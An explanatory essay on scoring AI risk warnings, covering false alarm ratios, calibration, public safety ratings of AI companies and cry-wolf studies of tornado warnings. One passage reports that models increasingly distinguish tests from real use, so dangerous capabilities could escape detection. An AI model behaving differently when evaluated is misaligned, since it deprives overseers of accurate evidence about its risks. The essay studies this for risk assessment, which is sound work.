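# How the frequency and calibration of AI risk warnings affect whether they are acted on

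## What AI risk reports are and how a warning is scored

An AI risk report is any document assessing how dangerous an AI system or a developer's practices are. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments regularly publish these reports. Many contain warnings, meaning statements that a danger is serious enough to call for action. Readers may stop reacting if warnings come often and the verdict is always negative. They may act more readily when the strength of a warning matches the danger. Weather services, hospitals, banks and auditors have faced this problem for decades and supply most of the evidence on it. Few researchers have studied it for AI.

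### Who writes the reports, and for whom

A system card is the report that a developer publishes when it launches a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes system cards as an attempt to document a system's intended uses and limitations, and notes that adoption is uneven. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a current example. The card's lead writer, David Robinson, has since resigned in protest at the company's safety culture, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. A company can use the tests behind a card to decide whether to release the model. Outsiders see the public version only at launch, too late to affect the release, so they decide whether to use the model and with what precautions.

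A company's own risk report covers more ground because it assesses several models and their safeguards together. In February 2026 Anthropic issued its first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles catastrophic risks. A new one follows every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August edition runs to 186 pages. In that edition Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also disclosed there that it had no plan to release a stronger internal model, "Model 2", though it was not slowing development broadly. The readers include the company's leadership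 and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic states that the Trust may request an outside review of any risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, welcomes the added transparency but notes that these reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Companies differ in how they turn such findings into decisions. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, some withhold a model or stop development once it reaches a certain level of capability. Others apply stricter safeguards at each successive level. Regulators also read these reports, since some frameworks, including the European Commission's, require a company to justify deploying a model.

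Outside evaluators also write risk reports. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined the misalignment risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and all four companies took part. Governments run tests too, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Such work can inform a company's choices about release and safeguards, and it gives governments a view of the risks that does not depend wholly on the developer.

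That view is more independent in some cases than in others. In the early audits that Ziosi and colleagues discuss, the developer often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto a negative result. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

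The main document for lawmakers is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it influences legislation only indirectly.

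AI developers also report risks to investors. Anthropic's prospectus, filed before its stock-market launch, has over 90 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported. Campaigners and research groups publicly judge developers through ratings or signed statements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, describe the MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026, which their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led and more than 1,000 people signed.

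Internal memos are the hardest kind to study. They can shape decisions about training a model or deploying it internally, long before the public hears of it. Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about these internal decisions than about public releases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is unusual in having a section on the company's review process before internal deployment.

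### Four outcomes, and two figures that people confuse

Meteorologists have a standard method for scoring warnings, which CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, describes in a guide to forecast verification. For each case, they record whether a warning was issued and whether the event occurred. A warning followed by the event is a hit, an event without a warning is a miss, and a warning without the event is a false alarm. A case with neither is a correct silence, which CAWCR calls a "correct negative".

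Suppose assessors examine 1,000 AI systems, of which 10 are dangerous. They flag 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 hits | 99 false alarms | 108 |
| No warning | 1 miss | 891 correct silences | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the assessors gave a warning, here 99 of 990, or 10%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turned out false, here 99 of 108, or about 92%. Both figures are correct and describe the same assessments, so the assessors' defenders could quote the first and their critics the second.

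The distance between the two figures comes from the base rate, which is how often the danger is present before anyone reads a report. Here it is 1%. If *h* is the share of dangerous cases that the assessors flag, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the base rate, then

false alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*].

If the base rate were 10%, so that 100 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, the same assessors would produce 90 hits and 90 false alarms. The ratio would drop to 50% although their skill had not changed. To reach 50% at the original base rate with the same nine hits, they would have to cut their false alarms from 99 to 9, a false alarm rate of under 1%. When a danger is rare, most warnings from even careful assessors will be wrong, so a high ratio is weak evidence of careless work.

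Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. These assessors are right in 900 cases out of 1,000, but a colleague who never warned about anything would be right in 990. CAWCR cautions against this measure because the most common outcome dominates it, and for rare events the most common outcome is that nothing happens.

Specialists also confuse the rate with the ratio. The abstract of *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on tornado warnings in the United States, gives a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for 2003, but defines it as the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, which is the ratio. The journal *Weather and Forecasting* later published a corrigendum (2009) titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?". The confusion may be partly due to meteorology adopting the vocabulary late. Glahn (2004) traces the prominence of "base rate", "hit rate" and "false alarm rate" in the field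 largely to a borrowed technique, the relative operating characteristic, which plots hits against false alarms. Anyone who reads that most AI warnings are false, or that few are, needs to know which denominator the writer used.

A high ratio can also be deliberate. CAWCR gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a miss are so serious that forecasters may be justified in predicting fog too often. How much to overpredict depends on the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is better than doing nothing. It also depends on whether false alarms reduce trust and make people less likely to respond to later warnings (the cry-wolf effect).

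### Calibration, discrimination and severity

Yes-or-no warnings can be scored by counting outcomes. Many assessors instead give a probability or a grade, and scoring those requires a way to judge how good they are.

Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated assessor gives cases a 20% chance of being dangerous, about a fifth of them turn out to be dangerous. Discrimination is how much stronger an assessor's warnings are in dangerous cases than in harmless ones.

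An assessor can be well calibrated without being able to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Anna reports a 1% chance of danger for each of the 1,000 systems. Ten are dangerous, so her calibration is perfect, but her reports are useless for finding the ten. Ben gives 90% to each dangerous system and 50% to each harmless one. He separates the two groups without error, but his calibration is terrible because none of the systems he rates at 50% is dangerous. A reader who knew Ben's record could treat his 50% as an all-clear. Anna's reports can't be corrected this way because they are all the same. But correcting Ben's reports requires a track record, and assessors have hardly any for the gravest AI risks.

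Severity calibration, which is separate from probability calibration, is how well the strength of a warning matches the size of the harm that the evidence supports. Suppose an assessor issues forty warnings at 5% each, and two come true, as expected. If she called the harm catastrophic in all forty, but the evidence in most of them supported nothing worse than a day's outage, her severity ratings were poorly calibrated even though her probabilities were sound.

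A report's format can hide this fault. Ziosi and colleagues list the example formats for risk estimates in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One is a single verbal score, such as "moderate" or "critical". Another is a matrix that rates probability and impact separately, such as "unlikely" and "high". A reader given only the single score cannot tell whether it describes a likely minor harm or an unlikely severe one. The August headings in Anthropic's report have some of the same ambiguity, since the company rates "expected harm" from known misalignment as "low", and expected harm combines likelihood with size.

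### Why AI warnings are hard to score

A weather service can check thousands of forecasts against the actual weather, but the worst AI harms are rare or have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data for improbable, severe risks are sparse or absent, and that this makes the risk of loss of control, in particular, harder to estimate. Structured questioning of experts can fill the gap, but its limits for frontier AI have not been studied enough.

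Experience would be slow to settle a dispute between two risk estimates. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a severe incident at 5% per model, another puts it at 1%, and 20 models then pass without incident. If the models are independent, the chance of this result is 36% under the higher estimate and 82% under the lower. The result favours the lower estimate by a factor of only a little more than two, which should not greatly change the view of anyone who had good reasons for the higher one.

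A warning about AI can also change the outcome if developers act on it, whereas a tornado forecast does not alter the tornado's path. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, the original concern may have been a false alarm, or the safeguards may have worked. Scoring warnings only by whether harm occurred would count both cases as false alarms, and so would penalise warnings that prevented harm.

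Many reports also lack a probability and a date, the two things a scorer needs most. The August headings in Anthropic's report use "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and no later event could prove a rating of "somewhat unlikely" wrong. Readers can even disagree about whether a document contains a warning. OpenAI released its Astra model with a system card that thezvi described as "screaming that things are horribly wrong".

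Some warnings do give a probability and a deadline. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, CBS News reported. If the figure is just above 10%, survival is still far more likely, so a decade without disaster would be only weak evidence against his estimate. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects that claims about catastrophic risk can look precise and empirical without being so, and urges readers to examine the assumptions and the actual pathways to disaster. Ziosi and colleagues make the milder point that a number can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Both objections have force, but they concern how well founded a number is, and calibration can't be measured without a number.

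Scorers would also have to agree on what counts as the event. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document, describes a gap in a classifier (an automated filter) that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. After disclosing the gap, the company retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier, milder rating was a miss if the event is the gap itself, but the gap alone does not make it a miss if the event is an attack. Test results do not settle such questions. Ziosi and colleagues stress that evaluations alone cannot express risk, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

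Because outcomes are so scarce, reviewers tend to grade the argument. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was "very low". METR could reach that conclusion without finding that the risk was high. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR similarly questioned the method in its October review of the August report but affirmed that the risk is low. Such a review can test whether a rating fits the evidence behind it, which is most of what severity calibration requires. Only a long run of dated predictions could show how often the same company's "very low" ratings prove right.

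## What a report that is always negative can tell its reader

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reader should assign to a danger after seeing a report. After a flag, it is one minus the false alarm ratio. With *h* (the share of dangerous cases flagged), *f* (the false alarm rate) and *p* (the base rate) as before, that is

*hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

If an assessor flags everything, *h* and *f* both equal 1 and the expression reduces to *p*, the figure the reader started with. The same happens whenever *h* equals *f*, so an assessor who flags cases by tossing a coin is just as uninformative.

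Suppose 20 AI systems await review and 5 of them are dangerous. A reader who knows nothing else about a system should put its chance of being dangerous at 25%. Assessor A flags all 20. Assessor B flags 4 of the 5 dangerous systems and 4 of the 15 harmless ones.

| | Systems flagged | Dangerous among them | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 20 | 5 | 25% | A is never silent |
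| Assessor B | 8 | 4 | 50% | 1 in 12, about 8% |

B flags dangerous systems three times as often as harmless ones (80% against 27%), so a flag raises the odds that a system is dangerous from 1:3 to 1:1. The absence of a flag lowers the reader's estimate, because the estimates must still average 25% across all 20 systems.

A's reports cannot change what anyone does, even though A missed no dangerous systems and B missed one. A reader whose action threshold is 20% will act on every system, and one whose threshold is 30% will act on none, and both could have decided this without A. B's reports change the decision for any threshold between about 8% and 50%. A reader with a threshold of 5% would act on all 20 systems whatever B wrote, and would need an assessor whose silence is stronger evidence of safety.

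Reports that are always reassuring have the same problem. An assessor who clears all 20 systems also leaves the estimate at 25%. When Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", the change was informative partly because the company had shown that the rating could change.

All this concerns the verdict alone. A report that always ends in "unsafe" may still describe a particular flaw that an engineer can fix.

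### Blind assessors and bad worlds

An assessor whose verdicts are always negative may be unable to tell good cases from bad ones, or may be competent and assessing cases that are all bad. The reader should ignore the first kind of assessor and take the second very seriously.

The run of flags only partly helps a reader tell the assessors apart. Suppose all 20 systems really are dangerous and an assessor's misses are independent. B, who catches 80% of dangerous systems, would flag all 20 only about 1% of the time, so a perfect run from someone known to have B's catch rate would be suspicious. An assessor who catches 99% would flag all 20 about 82% of the time, and a reader could hardly distinguish that assessor from A by counting flags.

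A reader can learn more from other features of the reports. Even if every case is bad, a competent assessor should find some worse than others, so the grades should vary. The reasons should be specific to each case. If a criticism would still hold with another company's name in it, the assessor may not have looked closely. The assessor should also state what would earn a pass, so that a reader can check whether anyone could meet that condition and whether the verdict changes when someone does.

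None of these signs is conclusive, because grades can vary for irrelevant reasons, such as how much a company publishes.

### The colour-coded terror alerts

In 2002 the United States government introduced a five-colour scale of terrorist threat, from green to red. In 2006, after discovering a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain, officials raised the level for aviation from yellow to red and then lowered it to orange. The Associated Press (2009) reported that the level had not changed between then and September 2009. An archived copy of the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page from November 2010 still shows the national level at "elevated" and the airlines at "high", or orange.

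A constant warning can help a reader make some comparisons but not others. In this case, a traveller could learn that the department worried more about aircraft than about other targets, but not whether this week was more dangerous than last week.

Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered a 60-day review of the alert system in 2009. The task force agreed that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst showed "a disturbing lack of public confidence" in it, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). According to the findings that Security Debrief reproduced, this was because the system was poor at informing the public credibly, though it served institutions better, and had no staff dedicated to managing it in a crisis. The task force asked for criteria for issuing an alert or changing the level, and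 a protocol for giving the public the supporting information.

Those requests closely match the missing pass condition and case-specific reasons. Without them, an outsider could not tell whether years of yellow reflected a steady threat or officials' fear of lowering the level. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* pointed to politicians' reluctance to lower it. An official who expects blame for a missed attack but not for needless alarm has a reason to overreport, a problem economists have modelled in banks.

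The members split over whether to scrap the colours, but they recommended a new baseline of blue, or "guarded", one step above the lowest level, according to Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Yellow would then have meant that something was out of the ordinary. The department chose to drop the scale altogether. Carafano and Zuckerman (2010) welcomed that plan in *The Current Threat Level*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that had urged reform since 2004. The department replaced the system in 2011.

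This is decent evidence that officials came to think a constant warning was not worth keeping. It is weaker evidence about the public, because the "indifference" was the judgement of 17 panel members, not a measurement of behaviour. The Associated Press observed that the panel's balanced membership was also meant to provide political cover for any change.

### Public ratings of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies' safety practices in four editions of its AI Safety Index. The first, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In mid-2025, Anthropic led with a C+ and OpenAI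 followed with a C, according to *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian article published by Bug. The top grade was C+ again in December 2025 and July 2026.

Anyone who had followed the series could have predicted the July headline that no company does well, but the grades were harder to predict. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose scores run from 0 to 4.3.

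| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

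(The institute's own text gives OpenAI a C+ in summer 2026, but its table gives a C.)

Every edition finds that no company is adequate, but the report still tells a good deal to someone choosing between companies, such as a job applicant or a corporate customer. The ranking also changes. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The existential safety column, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, is much less informative because six of the nine companies share an F.

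The index does fairly well on the other signs of a competent assessor. Seven reviewers grade against absolute standards, so the method does not force any company to fail. They give specific reasons, such as that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group and that Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement. The institute also tells each company what to change. But it does not say how much a change would raise a company's grade, such as whether OpenAI would get a B if it removed the override, because reviewers weight the indicators as they see fit and their individual grades stay confidential.

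A more serious difficulty is that the reviewers rely mainly on public information, which the institute admits makes it hard to separate poor transparency from poor practice. The four companies that did not answer its survey in 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) also took the four lowest places. They may be the least safe of the nine, or they may have lost marks for disclosing too little. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* carried Mistral's explanation that the framework does not suit a developer of open models, which users can download and modify.

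*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked more narrowly at companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. It scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

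Scores this low can make readers suspect that no company could pass. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, but they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying its peers, while the remaining 46 points would require commitments that no company has yet made. Such a figure is useful for any harsh assessor to publish because it separates faults that companies could fix now from those that may need new methods. Stelling and colleagues also give a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

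The whole industry falls short in both ratings, but the ratings are not independent. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the other assessment, and also used SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's assessment with 24%. When the ratings differ, it is often because they measure different things. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on written commitments (21% to 20%), but lower in the institute's index, which also counts research and testing.

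### What changed between editions

Some practices improved. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only company with a published whistleblowing policy, and by July 2026 Anthropic had one too. Meta published a fuller safety framework, and Google DeepMind extended its own to cover manipulation and internal deployment. Five companies answered the survey for the winter 2025 edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described as a first. Five also answered in 2026, although xAI had dropped out.

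Other practices got worse. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if dangers came too close. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Anthropic still kept its C+. The overall grade averages six domains, so it can stay the same despite the change that most troubles the reviewers.

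Stelling and colleagues found that two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment. xAI promised external testing of its safeguards in its February 2025 draft, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers access to some material. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020–2024, and the company replaced this with a vaguer reference to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's public wording can weaken without its internal practice weakening. They contrast these unexplained edits with Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, which the company justified at length.

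It is hard to tell whether the ratings caused any of these changes. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline as having some of the worst winter grades. Meta's grade then improved slightly, while the other two fell to an F. The institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States, which could account for much of the improvement. Since the index covers nearly all the leading developers, there is also no unrated group to compare them with.

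### How firms respond to bad ratings

Research on pollution includes such a comparison. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied the environmental ratings of KLD Research & Analytics, an agency whose scores help investors avoid irresponsible companies. When KLD widened its coverage, it began rating firms that had not asked for a rating. This created a natural experiment, because the timing depended on KLD's decision rather than the firms' conduct.

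The study covered nearly 600 American firms, according to *Social responsibility*, Duurzaam Ondernemen's summary of the working paper. Firms that first received a poor rating went on to improve their environmental performance more than the others did. According to Toffel's earlier abstract, *Shamed and Able*, this is expected because a poor rating threatens a firm's legitimacy, and firms that can improve cheaply should improve most. Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated* notes that firms in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve. AI companies have faced little binding regulation until recently, so they may respond less strongly to poor ratings.

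Sharkey and Bromley later used the same agency's ratings to study firms' toxic emissions, measured in pounds per year. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes how they compared firms that joined the list between 2001 and 2004 with firms that stayed off it. Poorly rated firms again tended to cut emissions more than well-rated or unrated ones. Emissions are a much firmer measure than any available for AI, where a company can raise its grade by publishing a better policy. The institute's reviewers found several companies whose treatment of whistleblowers did not match their written policies.

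Other studies are less encouraging. In *Board reform versus profits*, Rowley, Shipilov and Greve say that early findings on how organisations react to rankings diverge. They theorise that managers put established profit goals ahead of the goals that a public rating introduces. This is a serious worry for AI, because a company that slows down to fix a fault may lose ground to a competitor.

Good ratings can have drawbacks too. Research summarised in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) found that firms publicly rated as generous later gave less to charity. The researchers suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money and disliked the extra scrutiny. An assessor should therefore not give passes as encouragement. Varied verdicts are useful because they help readers tell companies apart.

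None of these studies tests what happens when every firm in an industry gets the same bad grade. The closest evidence is Sharkey and Bromley's work on peers, which suggests that rated firms may respond more when more of their competitors also have ratings. That would favour rating the whole industry, but it doesn't show how firms respond when their competitors' ratings are equally bad. If shame works by comparison, a shared F should exert less pressure, because customers and recruits have no better-rated company to turn to. The AI Safety Index should then exert the most pressure where companies differ, as on whistleblowing, and the least on faults they share. The leading companies' joint retreat from their pause pledges fits that prediction, but ordinary competition would explain it just as well, since several frameworks explicitly let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals lack them.

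## Whether false alarms make people stop responding

An assessor whose verdicts vary can still lose readers if too many of the warnings prove false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened volunteers with electric shocks, called off the threat, and found that the next threat frightened them less. Many forecasters now worry that people will stop taking shelter if they hear too many false warnings.

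The cry-wolf argument has four premises:

1. No harm follows most warnings.
2. The people who receive the warnings notice this.
3. Noticing it lowers their trust in the source.
4. Lower trust makes them respond less to the next warning, even a true one.

All four have to hold. If people respond less but never noticed the false alarms, something other than lost trust is responsible. Breznitz's experiments mainly concern fear, and a less frightened person may still take shelter, so testing the argument also requires evidence about what people do. Much of that evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, where the National Weather Service checks its warnings against what happened.

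### Most tornado warnings are false, but few people realise it

The service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74% of tornado warnings over five years were false by this standard. The premise that most warnings are not followed by harm is therefore true of tornado warnings.

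The public seems largely unaware of how often tornado warnings are false alarms. Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in 17 places between 2008 and 2010, within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning there, and completed 804 interviews. They asked how often false alarms happened locally, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. About 65% of people answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict its residents' answers.

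Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found an even wider gap between perceived and actual false alarm ratios. They ran four online surveys with 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. Respondents who estimated their area's false alarm ratio put it at 39% on average, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%. The correlation between the perceived and actual ratios was almost zero.

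One reason is that the Weather Service spreads its warnings widely but has no routine way of announcing afterwards that one was false, or why. A family that spends twenty minutes in the cellar and hears nothing more may assume that the tornado hit the other side of the county.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning of an event that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described an alert issued without good cause, and a few of these spoke of being lied to. About 7% thought of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. Someone who counts only baseless alerts will count far fewer false alarms than the Weather Service does.

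The timing of the interviews may also have lowered the answers. A tornado had struck in most of the 17 places, and people who have just seen one are unlikely to dwell on false alarms.

False alarms are much harder to overlook when a whole town hears the siren and can see that nothing has happened. After repeated false alarms in Carnation, Washington, a resident told Nautilus that she and others were experiencing "the 'cry wolf' thing". She said she would probably panic if the siren sounded again, but would wait to find out whether the danger was real. She had not stopped responding altogether, but a delay can be fatal when people have only minutes to leave.

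### False alarms do not always cost trust

In Trainor and colleagues' survey, people who trusted their local weather providers more thought that false alarms were rarer. This could be because false alarms reduce trust, as in the cry-wolf argument, or because people who already like a forecaster forgive or forget the errors. A county's actual false alarm ratio is better evidence because residents' opinions of the forecaster cannot change it. Trust was slightly lower in counties with higher ratios (correlation −0.12).

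According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the Weather Service, and with it people's intention to respond to future tornadoes. An assessor therefore can't protect their credibility just by warning less, since failing to warn of a disaster also reduces trust.

Lim and colleagues' results suggest that many people do not resent false alarms. Respondents who thought false alarms were common were no more likely than others to call tornado alerts inaccurate. People reported much more relief and gratitude when a warning proved false than during the warning itself, and no more anger. About 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said that they would second-guess them. Respondents were describing hypothetical behaviour and may have wanted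 to appear sensible, but their answers are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of trust.

Explaining a false alarm afterwards may help keep people responding to later warnings. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) advises that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. She adds that repeated false alarms are more damaging, and that warnings of hazards with a high false alarm ratio have become less effective over time at prompting people to act early.

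### What people do when the next warning comes

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes in US areas with different false alarm ratios from 1986 to 2004, holding other factors constant. Where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

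They also found that false alarms and warning lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They inferred that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Casualty counts are an indirect measure of response because they don't show who heard the warning or what they did. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done. In counties with a higher false alarm ratio, fewer people had taken any protective action, which included sheltering, protecting property and looking for more information. The difference was largest for sheltering. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in a county's ratio. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms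 and protective behaviour, but they urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

Lim and colleagues found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether people had acted. The second result is also evidence against alert fatigue, a fall in response caused by the sheer number of warnings.

The table puts the two surveys on the same scale, using their published coefficients and standard errors. It shows how the odds of taking protective action change when a county's false alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher.

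| Survey | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The intervals barely touch, so bad luck or small samples alone don't explain why the later surveys found no effect. If the effect in the southeast had been as large as Trainor and colleagues' central estimate, Lim and colleagues should have detected it.

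Even the survey that supports the cry-wolf argument's conclusion, by Trainor and colleagues, gives little support to its explanation that false alarms change behaviour by reducing trust. The actual false-alarm ratio predicted people's behaviour, but their beliefs about false alarms did not, and their trust in forecasters was not a statistically significant predictor. It would be odd for people to lose trust because of false alarms they had not noticed. Trainor and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the causal explanation are missing.

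Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning, the opposite of what the cry-wolf argument predicts. Acting on warnings may have caused the belief, because someone who goes to the shelter at every warning has more occasions to find out that nothing happened than someone who sleeps through them. Lim and colleagues also cite a study that supports the cry-wolf argument, Jauernic and van den Broeke's 2017 study of undergraduates in Nebraska, in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

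### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted as a response. Trainor and colleagues counted looking for more information as protective action, whereas Lim and colleagues asked about a physical response such as collecting supplies or going to a safe place. The studies also relied on memory to different degrees. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within about a month, but their response rate was only 11%. Lim and colleagues asked about past tornadoes in general and acknowledge that hindsight may have distorted the answers.

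False alarm ratios also vary less in the southeast. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false, and most of the rest lived in counties with very high ratios. Residents may not notice the difference between 85% and 95%, even if the difference between 40% and 90% would matter.

Another problem is that Trainor and colleagues averaged each county's false alarm ratio over three years, including the year of the event they were asking about. If a tornado hit, it lowered the ratio and gave residents a good reason to shelter. A false warning raised the ratio, and people who looked outside and saw nothing had less reason to shelter. This could produce some of the association even if past false alarms affected no one.

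The most general difficulty is separating the effect of forecast accuracy from the effects of other differences between places. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, point out that forecast accuracy probably varies with where people live, and so do income, background risk and attitudes to danger. Researchers can control for some of these differences but can never be sure they have accounted for all of them. The same objection applies to the casualty figures.

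Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,000 residents of the United Kingdom. Each participant received 500 points, worth £5, in each of ten imaginary seasons, and would lose them in an extreme season unless they had bought protection. Before each season, participants saw a forecast giving the probability of an extreme season and stated how much they would pay for protection. Forecasts of 60% or more were marked as warnings. One group had an accurate forecaster, another had one that gave too many warnings, and a third had one that gave too few. In the tenth season all three groups got accurate forecasts, so any difference between them in what they would pay came from their earlier experience.

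Among people who received a warning in the tenth season, those with the accurate forecaster offered 330 points on average, and those with the overcautious one offered 305. This is a cry-wolf effect, because the researchers controlled who experienced the false alarms, but it is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had earlier tested the effect with decisions about salting icy roads.

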